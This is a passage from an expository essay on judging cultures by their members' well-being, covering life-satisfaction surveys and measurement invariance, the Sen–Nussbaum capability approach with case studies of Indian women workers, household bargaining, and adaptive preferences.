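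The average rating was 6.8. Site averages ranged from 5.1 among farmers in Chiredzi, Zimbabwe, to 8.6 among farmers in the western highlands of Guatemala, and four sites averaged above 8. *Happy without money* reports a similar result from communities in two countries. Satisfaction was highest in the communities where people used money least, and three separate measures of well-being gave consistent results.

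These figures aren't directly comparable with Gallup's, because people usually give higher numbers for life satisfaction than for the ladder. The difference was 0.3 to 0.6 points in older surveys and a full point in the latest round of the World Values Survey, and it tends to be larger where incomes are low. Subtracting a full point would leave the 19 sites at 5.8, still higher than any of the countries below 4,500 dollars.

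The way the interviews were conducted raises more doubts. Galbraith and colleagues questioned only household heads, meaning people with authority over the household's labour and resources, so the averages leave out everyone who lives under that authority. At the four sites where interviewers gave examples of what might make a life satisfying or unsatisfying, ratings averaged 5.8, against 7.1 at the others. The difference was not statistically significant, but with only four sites in one group, a test could easily miss a real effect.

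In the same study, household wealth accounted for about 5 per cent of the variation in life satisfaction between individuals. Adding the village each person lived in raised the share to 35 per cent. Something about places evidently matters much more than possessions do. It could be culture, such as how kin treat one another, or it could be health, safety or good soil. It could even be the interviewer, since a different research partner ran the survey at each site.

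### Does a 7 mean the same everywhere?

Suppose people in two countries are equally well off, by whatever theory of welfare is correct, but parents in one country teach their children never to boast. If modesty lowers each person's rating of their own life by one point, that country will average 6 and rank below the other, which averages 7.

Statisticians call the missing property measurement invariance. A measure is invariant across groups if people with the same amount of the thing it measures give the same answers on average, whichever group they belong to. For a questionnaire with several items, they model the answer to each item as

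answer = a + b × (underlying well-being) + error

In this equation, b is how much answers to the item change with well-being, and a is the level they start from. If every item has the same b in two countries, researchers can compare relationships, such as how closely well-being is tied to income in each. To compare averages, they also need every item to have the same a. Otherwise, one country may score higher only because its people start from a higher number. In the example, modesty lowers a by one and doesn't change b.

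This test compares answers to several items, so it cannot be used on the ladder alone. It finds only items that are out of line with the rest. If modesty lowers all the answers equally, the data look the same as they would if people really were worse off.

There are signs that the problem is real. Japan comes last on the flourishing index by more than half a point. Two of the items ask people how true it is that they always act to promote good, and that they can always give up some happiness now for greater happiness later. A modest person will hesitate to call either completely true. The items are also much more closely correlated in some countries than in others. Padgett and colleagues found that life satisfaction had an average correlation of 0.72 with the rest of the index in Hong Kong and 0.24 in Kenya. Kenyans may understand the questions differently, or their lives may more often go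 well in one respect and badly in another.

Migrants offer a way to check whether people learn in childhood how to rate their lives. If they do, they should keep rating them the same way after they move. *Migration as a Test of the Happiness Set Point Hypothesis* (Helliwell, Bonikowska and Shiplett, 2016) compared immigrants to Canada with people in the countries they had left. The paper mainly tested the idea that each person has a fixed level of happiness and returns to it after any change, but the results also bear on answering habits.

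The comparison first covered 56 countries of origin and later 100. Nearly every group of immigrants to Canada gave ratings close to those of other Canadians. If upbringing determined the answers, immigrants from dissatisfied countries would have stayed dissatisfied. Across the first 56 countries, immigrants averaged more than a point above people in their countries of origin, and those from the least satisfied countries gained most. Their ratings also stayed level over the first twenty years after arrival, whereas they would have drifted if immigrants had slowly changed how they answered.

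Some differences did persist after migration. Immigrants from Latin America rated their lives a little higher than other immigrants did, and those from East Asia a little lower. Ratings in the two regions differ from predictions in the same directions in worldwide comparisons. Helliwell and colleagues describe a study by the economist Claudia Senik in which emigrants from France remained less satisfied than other people in their new countries. We can't determine from these ratings whether migrants keep a way of answering or a way of living.

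Immigrants are also not a random sample of the people they leave behind. Canada selects for education and for command of English or French. Adjusting for age, education, health and similar characteristics hardly changed the results, and in Gallup's data, people who most want to move to Canada rate their lives no higher than those who would rather stay. But migrants may differ in ways that nobody measured, such as already being less attached to the customs around them and quicker to take up new ones. About 1 per cent of immigrants left each year during their first decade, and perhaps as many as one in five left in the first year alone. Some of them presumably went home because they were disappointed.

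A lottery avoids most of these difficulties. One study followed Tongans who had entered a lottery for the right to move to New Zealand. Those who moved reported better mental health but less happiness than a control group, so even with a lottery, the conclusion depends on which measure is used.

### Does everyone want to be as happy as possible?

A ranking by satisfaction treats ten as the ideal score for everybody. In *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living*, Krys, Kostoula and colleagues (2024) argue that this ideal belongs mainly to Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. They combined two surveys covering 61 countries in total. People rated their own satisfaction and said how strongly an ideal or perfect person would agree with statements about being satisfied with life.

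In the larger survey, 97 per cent thought the ideal person would be at least a little happy, but only about 15 per cent chose the maximum. In Germany and Iceland, about 85 per cent put the ideal at "very happy" or above, while in Japan, Ghana, Nigeria, Pakistan and Bhutan, at least 70 per cent put it lower. Ideals tended to be higher in countries that were richer, better educated and more individualist, even after the researchers allowed for how satisfied people actually were.

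International bodies can go wrong by ignoring how satisfied people in a culture think one ought to be. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, told the Japanese government to do something about its students' low life satisfaction, though the students had rated their lives above the midpoint of the scale. Krys and colleagues object that nobody had asked Japanese people how satisfied one ought to be.

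How damaging the objection is depends on the theory of welfare. A hedonist can accept all these findings and reply that people who don't want more happiness are mistaken about what is good for them, but someone who holds a desire theory can't say that. The objection applies only partly to the ladder, because its top step is whatever life the respondent thinks best, so a monk who wants calm and has it can put himself on ten.

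The survey evidence is also open to question. When asked about a perfect person, people may describe what they think they should be rather than what they want. Countries with higher ideal satisfaction also tend to have higher actual satisfaction, with a correlation of 0.83 in the larger survey. That would happen if people in some places avoided high numbers whatever the question. Krys and colleagues reply that north-western Europeans choose the highest ideals even though they are not especially prone to extreme answers.

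Researchers can also build measures around other ideals. *Happiness around the world* describes a scale developed in Japan that asks people, among other things, whether their lives are as happy as those of the people around them. Researchers could also measure people's sense of meaning, which would rank countries differently. In a study of 132 countries cited by Krys and colleagues, people in countries with higher average life satisfaction tended to report less meaning in life.

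### Why a country's score is not its culture's score

The migrant study supports the scale but weakens the case for using the scores to judge cultures. New arrivals in Canada still hold most of what they learned at home. If they rate their lives much as other Canadians do, then most of the gap between Canada and their old countries must come from things they did not bring with them, such as wages, courts, hospitals and safe streets. Some of it may come from Canadian culture, since immigrants benefit from living among people who trust strangers and help their neighbours, but the ratings can't separate these influences.

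In their World Happiness Report chapter, Helliwell and colleagues explain about three-quarters of the variation in ladder scores with six factors: income, healthy life expectancy, having someone to count on, freedom to choose what to do with one's life, generosity and perceived corruption. Culture probably influences all of them, but so do governments, natural resources and luck.

War can affect a country's average rating more than anything else does. Eight countries have lost more than a point since 2006–2010, and most of them are in or near major conflicts. Afghanistan's average fell by almost 2.7 points between the 2013 and 2026 reports, to 1.45. The Taliban's rules for women, who average only 1.26, presumably contribute to this, but so do poverty and decades of fighting. Padgett, Cowden and colleagues (2026) point out in *Cohort update* that some Israelis gave their first interviews for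 the Global Flourishing Study before the war that began on 7 October 2023, and others gave theirs afterwards. Israel's high score therefore combines ratings from before and after the war began.

One could try to subtract the effects of income, health and the other factors, and credit the remainder to culture. Latin American countries score about half a point above what the six factors predict, and some researchers attribute this to family and social life there. But the remainder includes everything that nobody measured, such as how people tend to answer survey questions. Subtraction can also remove too much. If a culture teaches people to trust one another, and that trust makes them richer, then subtracting the effect of income removes part of what the culture did for them.

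Countries also contain more than one culture. Two of Galbraith's sites are in China, where Tibetans in Shangri-la averaged 7.9 and Mongolians in the Ordos Desert 5.3, even though the Mongolians owned more per person. But interviewers in the Ordos expanded on the question, gave examples and used a visual aid, while those in Shangri-la did none of these. This weakens what would otherwise seem a much better comparison of cultures than Finland and Sierra Leone, since the two peoples live under one government and neither is destitute by the study's standards.

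Ratings are more useful for judging a single practice, because researchers can compare people who follow it with compatriots who don't. In the Global Flourishing Study, people who attend religious services more than once a week average 7.67 on the full index, and people who never attend average 6.86. VanderWeele and colleagues report that the gap is 2.33 points in Hong Kong but 0.15 in India. This variation is consistent with Radcliffe-Brown's warning about settings, and it makes a worldwide average a poor guide to what attendance does for people in any one place.

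Attending worship may not benefit worshippers, since people whose lives are going well may be more likely to attend. Interviewing the same people every year helps to show which comes first, and the study's organisers plan to do this for five years. According to Padgett and colleagues, 62 per cent of participants took part in the second round. In Hong Kong, where the gap between worshippers and others is widest, only 23.5 per cent did.

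## Is there a list of things any culture should make possible?

Surveys can miss harms that people don't know about or have learned to expect. Objective list theories can count such harms, because they don't define a good life by what people think of it. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave this kind of theory its usual name in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). His sample list of goods included knowledge, rational activity, the development of one's abilities and being a good parent. He listed being deceived and losing one's liberty or dignity as bad.

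Later defenders disagree about what belongs on the list. Guy Fletcher's *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being* (2013) lists achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue, but leaves out knowledge. Philosophers usually argue for an item by imagining two lives that differ only in that respect. Suppose two people are equally happy, but one has real friends and the other has companions who despise him and hide it well. Anyone who thinks the first life goes better must accept that friendship is good for people apart from the pleasure it brings. This method can support individual items, but it can't show that a list is complete.

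The capability approach is to judge a culture by how much easier or harder it makes friendship and achievement to get, since a culture cannot simply give them to people.

### What a person can actually do

The economist Amartya Sen began to develop the capability approach in a 1979 lecture. A functioning is something a person does or is, such as travelling to market or being well nourished. A capability is a real opportunity to achieve a functioning. In *Human Rights and Capabilities*, Sen (2005) illustrates the difference with Gandhi, who fasted to protest British rule in India. Gandhi was as badly nourished as a famine victim, but he could have eaten.

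How much people can do with their possessions depends on what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* calls conversion factors, which may be personal, sociopolitical or environmental. A bicycle gives its owner little or no mobility if a disability stops her from riding, if there are no passable roads, or if her family forbids her to ride. The last of these factors is a custom. Two women may own identical bicycles and live eight kilometres from the same clinic, yet only one of them can get there. A survey of household possessions would miss this difference.

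One custom can affect many goods at once. If custom forbids women to travel alone, they get less from bicycles, buses, schools and markets. Customs can also help, as when neighbours expect to mind one another's children. And they can make a capability more expensive. Sen cites Adam Smith's observation that the clothes people need "to appear in public without shame" depend on what others wear, so being respectable may cost more in a rich society than in a poor one.

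### Nussbaum's ten capabilities

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who worked with Sen from 1986, turned the approach into a partial theory of justice. She starts from the idea of a life worthy of human dignity and asks what such a life requires. Nussbaum (2003), in *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, gives ten answers, which in brief are being able to have or do the following:

1. Life: live to the end of a life of normal length.
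2. Bodily health: be in good health, with enough food and adequate shelter.
3. Bodily integrity: move about freely, be safe from assault, including at home, and make choices about sex and reproduction.
4. Senses, imagination and thought: use one's mind, with the help of an adequate education and freedom of expression and worship.
5. Emotions: love, grieve and feel justified anger, without fear stunting one's emotional growth.
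6. Practical reason: form an idea of what is good and plan one's life by it.
7. Affiliation: live with and care about others, who treat one as an equal.
8. Other species: live with concern for animals, plants and nature.
9. Play: laugh, play and enjoy recreation.
10. Control over one's environment: take part in politics, hold property and seek work on equal terms with others.

Each capability has a threshold, a minimum that a just society guarantees to every citizen. Nussbaum leaves each nation to specify the details. A society that leaves people below the threshold on one capability has failed them, however rich it is and however well they do on the other nine. The theory doesn't settle how to distribute opportunities once everyone has reached the minimum.

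No society has yet brought everyone up to every threshold on Nussbaum's list, so every culture fails the full standard, as it does Edgerton's test of meeting all its members' needs. We can still use the list to compare cultures by asking how many people fall short, and how far. Nussbaum wrote it mainly for constitutions and governments, so to apply it to a custom, we have to ask whether the custom itself or something else keeps people below a threshold.

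### Why Sen declined to fix a list

Sen has often drawn up short lists for particular purposes, but he refuses to endorse one for every purpose, because someone studying hunger needs a different list from someone drafting a declaration of rights. Lists also need to change as conditions do. When India became independent in 1947, it was reasonable to concentrate on elementary schooling and basic health and worry less about whether everyone could communicate across the country. The internet has since made such communication important to all Indians. People also learn from argument. Feminist economists, for example, drew attention to freedom from fixed family roles, which earlier writers had barely recognised. A permanent list would give any capability it left out zero weight in every future discussion.

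Sen wants the public to choose the items on the list and their weights through open discussion. Nussbaum replies that respect for discussion can't replace a commitment to some content. Freedoms conflict. A husband's freedom to have sex with his wife without her consent, for example, is incompatible with her control of her own body. A society has to decide which to protect, and it may well choose the wrong one if men dominate the discussion. Sen can answer that he counts only informed and unobstructed discussion, and wants it to include critics from other societies.

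But Jansson (2016), in *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'*, argues that Sen's procedure can't avoid assumptions about what is good for people. A woman can hardly take part in an unobstructed discussion if she can't read, if her husband beats her for speaking or if nobody treats her as an equal. So Sen's procedure seems to require several of Nussbaum's items before it can begin.

Sen also denies that any list of capabilities can be the whole standard. He imagines a woman who has decided to go out for the evening when the authorities order her out of the house. She does what she had already chosen to do, but they have still violated her freedom. Similarly, a family that forces a daughter to marry the man she already wanted does her some wrong, even if she loses no opportunity she cared about.

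### Customs that restrict women's paid work

In *Feminism and International Development*, the introduction to *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum describes two Indian women whose working lives depended heavily on custom.

Vasanti, in her early thirties, came from a high caste but was poor. Her caste had many rules about what a woman could properly do, and she had never learned to read. Her husband drank, gambled and beat her. He also had a vasectomy to get a cash payment from the local government, so she had no children to support her later. She went back to her brothers, who lent her money for a machine that rolls the edges of saris. She then repaid them with a loan from the Self-Employed Women's Association, a union with its own bank. By the time Nussbaum met her, she was earning 500 rupees a month, which Nussbaum calls a decent living, from work she could do without mixing with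 men.

Jayamma, a lower-caste woman in the state of Kerala, carried 500 to 700 bricks a day on her head at a kiln for about 45 years. Men did this job for a while and then moved on to moulding bricks or loading the kiln, which was lighter work and paid up to twice as much. Women never got the chance to learn these skills. In her mid-sixties Jayamma could no longer carry bricks, and she had no other work.

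The restrictions most directly affect the tenth capability, which includes seeking work on equal terms, but other losses follow. A wife with no income will find it hard to leave a violent husband, so she has less bodily integrity. She may also get less to eat. Nussbaum, citing the economist Ester Boserup, suggests that women in sub-Saharan Africa have a stronger claim to scarce food because they do so much of the productive work. There were about 102 women for every 100 men in that region, but fewer than 93 in India in 1991. If this explanation is right, restrictions on work also affect the first capability on the list, life.

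To show that a custom removes women's capability to work, we need to know what happens to women who try, such as whether their relatives threaten them or employers refuse to train them. Counting how many women have jobs isn't enough, because some may prefer to stay at home, as Gandhi chose to fast. Uma Narayan, another philosopher, told Nussbaum that when poverty drove upper-caste women of her mother's generation to take paid work, they tried to hide it from their relatives. This is good evidence that they were not free to work, since they would have had little reason to hide jobs that their relatives accepted.

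The effect of customs about work on women's survival is harder to establish. Experts mostly attribute India's missing women to unequal food and medical care, but customs about work are only one possible reason for that inequality. Kerala has more women than men, but its century of public effort on education could also explain this. A fair test would compare women with similar incomes, schools and clinics who live under stricter or looser customs about work.

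These women also faced obstacles other than custom. Jayamma's granddaughter had a nursing diploma, but it stayed in a box because corruption in the hospital system meant she would have had to pay 2,500 rupees for a chance at a job.

### Weighing losses against gains

A defender of the restrictions might say they keep women out of brick kilns and away from men who would harass them. Suppose we score a woman's control over her livelihood and her physical safety from 0 to 10. At home she scores 2 for livelihood and 7 for safety. With a job in town she would score 6 and 5.

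If both items count equally, the job is better by 11 to 9. If safety counts three times as much as livelihood, staying at home is better by 23 to 21. The two options tie when safety counts twice as much. Sen would want people to debate these weights and would expect the right ones to vary with circumstances. For example, food should take priority over shelter where people are starving, but shelter may matter more where they are well fed and homeless.

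Nussbaum would look at the thresholds first. If the threshold is 4 for both items, the custom leaves the woman below it on livelihood, while the job puts her above it on both, so the items don't need weights. If the threshold for safety is 6, she falls short on livelihood under the custom and on safety in the job. Nussbaum accepts that a society may then have to set temporary priorities, but the society still owes her what she lacks. The remedy is to make workplaces safer so that she no longer has to choose between the two.

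Nussbaum treats each person as an end, so a husband's enjoyment of having his wife at home can't offset her losses. But if nobody looks after children while their mothers work, the children's own capabilities are at stake, and a just society would have to provide care for them too.

### A list based on survival

Nussbaum bases her list on dignity, which people understand in different ways. In *Biological Adaptation in Human Societies* (2000), Peter Corning looks for a firmer basis in biology. He complains that Sen never explains what makes some capabilities basic. He defines a basic need as something without which an organism becomes less able to carry on productive activities, or less likely to survive and reproduce.

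This gives him fourteen primary needs: respiration, water, nutrition, waste elimination, sleep, a stable body temperature, mobility, physical safety, physical health, mental health, communication, social relationships, reproduction, and the care of offspring. The means of meeting them, which he calls instrumental needs, vary from place to place. For example, people may need a bicycle, a horse or snowshoes to meet the primary need for mobility.

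Corning's list can identify some harmful customs with little room for dispute. The Bena Bena of highland New Guinea, for instance, have a diet short of protein but a taboo on eating chickens and eggs, which are plentiful there. The taboo also counts as harmful under Nussbaum's list if it leaves people malnourished.

Corning's and Nussbaum's lists differ over freedom. Corning proposes to count the days in a year on which nothing restricts a person's normal functioning, as a measure of how well their needs are met. He calls each such day a "Darwin" and estimates that the United States achieved 88 per cent of its possible total in 1994. He admits that even an "unhappy slave" might come close to the maximum of 365, because the index isn't meant to measure freedom or well-being. A healthy, well-fed woman whose family never lets her take a job could score just as high. The lists also differ over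 children. Corning counts reproduction as a need, while Nussbaum lists choice about reproduction, so a woman who is childless by choice lacks something on his list but not on hers.

Biology therefore makes each entry on Corning's list easier to justify, since researchers can check whether people sicken or die without it. This doesn't show that survival and reproduction are all a culture should provide, and Corning doesn't say it does. His list works best as a minimum. A culture that leaves people without water or sleep is failing them by almost any standard, but a culture could meet all fourteen needs and still treat people badly.

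### Objections to the lists

One objection is that a list reflects the culture of whoever wrote it. The philosopher Alison Jaggar makes a version of this objection in *Reasoning about well-being* (2006), which examines how Nussbaum justifies her ten items. According to *A Discourse Ethics Defense of Nussbaum's Capabilities Theory*, Nussbaum relies mainly on intuitions about what is good and partly on a procedure for reaching agreement. Jaggar questions whether this covertly assumes that Nussbaum has the moral authority to decide, and, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Ethics* reports, criticises her for neglecting unequal power. For example, a professor has more power than a brick carrier. If the professor also decides whose intuitions have been distorted by poverty or habit, the brick carrier's disagreement may never count against the list.

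Nussbaum tries to leave room for disagreement. She treats the list as open to revision and words it abstractly, so that Germany, for example, can restrict speech more than the United States does. The list also covers only opportunities, which people are free not to use. The Amish, a Christian group in North America, think it wrong to take part in politics, but they can support other people's right to vote. Nussbaum argues that even a woman who believes in the seclusion of women could endorse the liberties on the list for all women while using few of them herself.

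These replies make the list easier to accept, but they don't settle who may revise it. *A Discourse Ethics Defense* proposes to justify the capabilities through discourse ethics, a theory on which norms are valid if everyone affected could agree to them in free discussion. That moves Nussbaum's position closer to Sen's. It also suggests testing the items separately, since Jaggar's objection doesn't show that any particular one is mistaken. Literacy does well in such a test because many women in Vasanti's union learned to read quickly once they saw other women using literacy as bank tellers and organisers. Their example doesn't show whether concern for other species belongs on the list. The general charge of imposing outside values also applies to other standards, including survey ratings and fitness.

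In the 1980s, the philosopher Peter Railton pressed a second objection, that a list may alienate people from their own good. It seems odd to tell a woman that her life is going well because she has knowledge and achievements if she cares about neither. Parfit suggested that what is good for people may be both having such things and wanting them. Fletcher chose items that already involve some engagement, such as friendship, which requires caring about the other person. But indifference to something doesn't always show that it isn't good for a person, because people may stop wanting what they have never been able to get.

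Nussbaum avoids much of this difficulty by requiring only that people have certain opportunities, which they may ignore. But it is unclear how much good an ignored opportunity does. A hermit who will never vote gains little from the right to do so. Her list is therefore better for judging what a culture offers than how well its carriers' lives go, since a culture could offer everything on the list and still have many lonely people.

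Critics also say that the weights are arbitrary. Sen thinks it is an advantage that people have to choose them openly. Income measures also use weights, namely market prices, but their users seldom discuss whether those prices reflect what matters. We can often reach a verdict without agreeing on exact weights. In the example of the job in town, everyone who counts safety less than twice as much as livelihood will favour the job. Thresholds reduce the need for weights, but somebody has to set the thresholds, and raising the safety threshold from 4 to 6 changed the result.

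### Why development indices say little about customs

In 1989 Sen helped the economist Mahbub ul Haq design the Human Development Index, which the United Nations Development Programme publishes. It now combines life expectancy, years of schooling and national income per person. The related global Multidimensional Poverty Index uses ten indicators of health, education and living standards, such as nutrition, school attendance and clean drinking water. A household counts as poor if it is deprived on at least a third of the weighted indicators.

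Both indices cover only a small part of Nussbaum's list, because their designers needed figures that many countries could supply. Neither records whether a woman may take a job or ride a bicycle. The poverty index also gives everyone in a household the same status, so it would have classed Vasanti and her husband alike while he was spending the household's money on alcohol. National averages leave out even more. Nussbaum (2012) pointed out in a lecture that South Africa under apartheid did very well in tables based on economic growth, although most of its people couldn't enjoy the country's prosperity.

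Like average survey ratings, these scores mix the effects of customs with those of everything else in a country. Comparing people within one city can separate these effects better. Vasanti's friend Kokila, who came from a lower caste, made pots and worked as a janitor in a conference hall. The two women lived under the same government and belonged to the same union, but different caste rules applied to them. Researchers who compared many such women, allowing for differences in income and education, could learn far more about those rules than from India's rank in either index.

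## Does people's approval of their own culture show that it is good for them?

Railton objected that, under an objective list, people can count as having a good life that means nothing to them. Asking people whether they approve of their own culture avoids this problem. Those who have to live with a custom judge it, and an outsider who thinks it harmful has to persuade them. Nobody has to settle beforehand whether literacy matters more than piety, because carriers can weigh the two for themselves.

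Approval could mean several things. A woman may say she approves of her culture when a researcher asks her. She may seem to show approval by staying when she could leave. Or she may endorse her culture on reflection, in a way that better information and less pressure would not change. People can do any one of these without the others. A monk may endorse the rule of his order but leave because he can't keep it. A wife may despise her husband's family but stay for the children.

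Present approval is the easiest of these to record, but people rarely have another culture in mind when they express it. They may also have good reasons to favour what they know. Nebel's *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* begins with the Coca-Cola Company's decision in 1985 to replace its classic drink with a sweeter one. The new version had done well in taste tests, but many customers wanted the old one back. Nebel argues that such attachments, which economists often call irrational, can be fully rational, because people may value a particular existing thing and not only the qualities that a replacement would have more of.

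A woman can love the songs she grew up with without thinking they are better than her neighbours' songs. If two peoples can each reasonably prefer their own culture, their approval doesn't show which culture serves its carriers better, or whether either serves them well.

### What staying and leaving show

Moving away takes far more effort than answering a survey, but it is hard to interpret as a judgment on a culture because migrants rarely choose between cultures alone. A nurse who moves from Manila to Toronto for the pay, joins a Filipino church there and cooks what her mother cooked has rejected a labour market but kept most of her culture. We can learn more from departures when little else changes. A young man who leaves an Amish farm for a town ten miles away still has the same government and hospitals, so his reasons probably have more to do with Amish life.

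Staying is harder to interpret. *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* (Sen 1987) describes a household as an arrangement in which both partners gain from living together but have opposed interests in how to divide the gains. The division depends partly on how each would fare if the arrangement collapsed, which Sen calls the breakdown position. For such problems, the mathematician John Nash proposed the division that maximises the product of the two people's gains over their breakdown positions.

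Suppose a couple's life together yields 10 units of welfare for them to divide. He would have 5 on his own. She would have only 1, because custom gives a divorced woman no land and little respect. If she gets x, her gain is x − 1 and his is (10 − x) − 5, so Nash's solution maximises

(x − 1)(5 − x)

The maximum is at x = 3, which leaves him with 7. Now suppose custom lets a divorced woman keep some land, so that she would have 4 on her own, while what he would have on his own stays the same. The same calculation gives her 4.5 and him 5.5.

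She stays in both cases, so we can infer only that marriage is better for her than leaving. The custom that makes divorce so bad for her also makes her marriage worse, but an observer who counted divorces would see no difference.

Sen claims only that a worse breakdown position tends to bring worse terms, not that couples follow Nash's formula. People also tend to get less when they attach little value to their own well-being or when their contribution to the household seems small, as a woman's may if she cooks and raises children without pay. A custom that teaches wives to think only of the family can therefore make them worse off even if no one ever mentions divorce.

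Something similar happens in whole communities. A sect that disinherits members who leave and teaches its children no trade that outsiders will pay for will probably keep more members than one that does neither.

### Approval under better conditions

Because actual approval is weak evidence, several philosophers have asked what people would approve of in better conditions. Railton proposed one version in his 1986 article "Moral Realism". In a passage that *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) quotes, he imagines giving an ordinary person, A, unlimited powers of imagination, faultless reasoning about means and ends, and complete, vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances. He calls this improved person A+. According to Railton, something is good for A if A+ would want his ordinary self to seek it if he were back in A's situation.

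Railton asks what A+ would want for A because the two need different things. A+ already knows every road, so he doesn't want a map. If A's good were whatever A+ wanted for himself, a map would be no good to A even when A was lost. Philosophers call this kind of mistake the conditional fallacy. Railton avoids it by treating A+ as an adviser, who can recommend the map to A.

The advisers of the men who approve of the initiation rite would know what the dying boys went through and what it is like to come of age by herding instead. Many would probably advise the men to give up the rite. But Railton gives each adviser better knowledge and reasoning without directly replacing the man's concerns. Vivid knowledge may change what a man wants, but if he cares more about honour than about his son's life, his adviser may too.

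Critics have also asked why we should trust the adviser. A+ has understood so many possible lives that he may have little in common with A. Railton's wording partly answers this, since A+ must advise on A's situation rather than his own, but it doesn't explain why we should idealise A in these ways and not others. If a philosopher adds vivid imagination because advisers without it would give bad advice, she must already have some idea of what good advice is.

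The philosopher Raymond Geuss instead tests a belief by asking whether people would give it up if they knew how they had come to hold it. His book *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981) analyses the Frankfurt School, a group of German social theorists who wanted to free people from ideology, meaning roughly false beliefs that help to keep an oppressive society going. *Critical theory in the Frankfurt School* (2013) explains that critics of this kind object to an ideology because it is a delusion, not because it is immoral. They therefore don't need to appeal to moral standards that the believers reject.

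A disreputable origin doesn't make a belief false. A child who learns from a bullying teacher that the earth is round has still learned something true. In a passage quoted in the New York Review of Books, Geuss says the critic objects to the falsity that a belief's origin makes likely, not to the origin itself. Baumann (2025), in *Marx and the Missing Theory of Ideology*, says an attitude with a social origin is ideological only if it also helps to sustain the social conditions that produced it. According to a review on LibraryThing, Geuss attributes a more demanding idea to the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. A set of beliefs is "reflectively unacceptable", on this view, if people could have acquired it only under coercion.

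A 1959 experiment by the psychologists Elliot Aronson and Judson Mills suggests a possible origin for the village men's approval. Some women students had to take an embarrassing test before they could join a discussion group, while others took a milder test or none. All of them then heard the same deliberately dull discussion, and those who had taken the most embarrassing test rated the group most highly. So the men may value their comradeship partly because they went through so much to gain it. One man might feel tricked if he learned this, while another might say that his friends are good friends whatever made him love them. The only way to find out how the men would react is to tell them and let them think about it.

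Bernard Williams proposes a "critical theory test" in *Truth and Truthfulness*. According to Aytac (2021), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, the test rests on the principle that people's acceptance of a justification for power must not be produced by the power it is supposed to justify. If village elders take the best land and also run the month in which boys learn that elders deserve it, the boys' later agreement is no evidence that the elders do deserve it. Their agreement would count for more if they had reached it by listening to several sides, including people with no land to gain.

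Williams hoped that the principle would detect subtle forms of coercion. Aytac objects that it concerns how people form their beliefs, and that people can fail the test even when nobody dominates them. For example, a health ministry might use flattering films to persuade the public that its hospitals are excellent. Once people knew about the films, they would have reason to distrust their opinion, but the hospitals might still be excellent. Failing the test removes one piece of evidence that an institution is good for people, but does not prove that it is bad for them.

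### Wanting only what one can get

The social theorist Jon Elster named *Sour Grapes* (1983) after the fable of a fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. He used the fable to explain adaptive preferences, which people form when they stop wanting what they can't have. "Adaptive" here has nothing to do with genetic fitness. Elster was criticizing the version of utilitarianism that judges social arrangements by how far they satisfy people's wants. By that standard, keeping the grapes from the fox seems to do him no harm, because he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't get them, so it is odd to use his wants to justify keeping them out of reach.

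Elster distinguished sour grapes from character planning, in which people deliberately reshape their desires, as a Stoic or a Buddhist might. The fox's preference changes without his noticing, through a process that spares him frustration, whereas the Stoic chooses the change and can give reasons for it. Elster added that sour grapes usually involves belittling what one can't have, while character planners tend to learn to enjoy what they have.

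Luc Bovens draws the distinction differently in *Sour grapes and character planning* (1992), arguing that only character planning leaves people with coherent preferences. A man who fails to get into medical school might decide that medicine is a dull career, yet still long for work that is difficult, useful and well respected. His opinion of medicine wouldn't fit the rest of what he wants. It would fit if he had taught himself to care less about prestige and more about free evenings.

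Sen applied the idea to people who are used to hardship. "The underdog comes to accept the legitimacy of the unequal order," he wrote in 1987. *Objectivity and Position* (Sen 1992) gives an example from a study of Bengal in 1944, the year after a great famine began there. Widows hardly ever reported being in "indifferent health", while many widowers did. The answers probably come from the survey that Lal and Seal published in *General rural health survey, Singur Health Centre, 1944* (1949).

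Sen argues that these women had come to accept discomfort and illness as part of ordinary life. The comparison alone doesn't prove this. Widowers could remarry far more easily than widows, so the men who were still single may have been older or sicker. Sen also cites death rates, which are better evidence because they don't depend on anyone's opinion. After the first months of life, Indian females had a higher death rate than males until age 35 or 40, but women reported no more illness than men, and sometimes much less.

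Sen found a similar mismatch between Indian states. People in Kerala could expect to live more than 70 years, compared with 57 in India as a whole, yet they reported by far the most illness. People in Bihar reported very little, although their death rates were extremely high. He thinks schooling and regular visits to doctors make people both healthier and more aware of what is wrong with them.

Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap (2017), in *Morbidity in India since 1944*, examined this explanation. In national surveys since the 1950s, Kerala has consistently reported more illness than average and Bihar less, much as Sen described. But when the economists compared individuals in a 2014 survey, those of lower social and economic status reported more illness than those of higher status. An earlier study they describe found that people with no education were about 2.5 times as likely as those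 who had studied beyond secondary school to report being sick in the previous fifteen days. However, a study within Kerala found that people in the highest spending group were 41 per cent more likely to report illness than those in the lowest.

The poor may still under-report illness, since they are probably sicker to begin with. The results also provide little evidence about widows. But they show that more deprived people do not always complain less.

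Nussbaum used adaptive preferences to argue that a theory of justice can't rest on what people happen to want. According to her, Vasanti had long thought her husband's violence was painful but part of a woman's lot, and Jayamma did not protest at earning less than men for heavier work. Nussbaum accepts that many adjustments are harmless, such as coming to accept that one can't fly. She objects when people get used to lacking something they are entitled to. She therefore needs her list of capabilities to say which adaptations are bad.

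The philosopher Serene Khader also defines the problem by what people lose, but objects to how Western feminists such as Nussbaum portray the women concerned. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, she describes them as agents making reasonable choices among limited options, not as people who lack autonomy or as mere victims of backward cultures. She calls a preference inappropriately adaptive if it is inconsistent with basic flourishing, the person formed it in conditions bad for flourishing, and we have reason to think she would change it after scrutinising it and living in better conditions. In Khader's view, an aid worker who suspects such a preference should begin by talking to the woman, not by overruling her.

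It is necessary to talk to people because the same choice can have different causes. *Adaptive Preference Tradeoffs* describes a mother who can't feed her daughter and marries her to a man with money so that the girl will survive. Many philosophers would call this an adaptive preference, but the paper argues that a forced trade-off is different. This mother might well call off the wedding if she had enough food, whereas a mother who had come to believe that girls ought to marry young would still go ahead with it.

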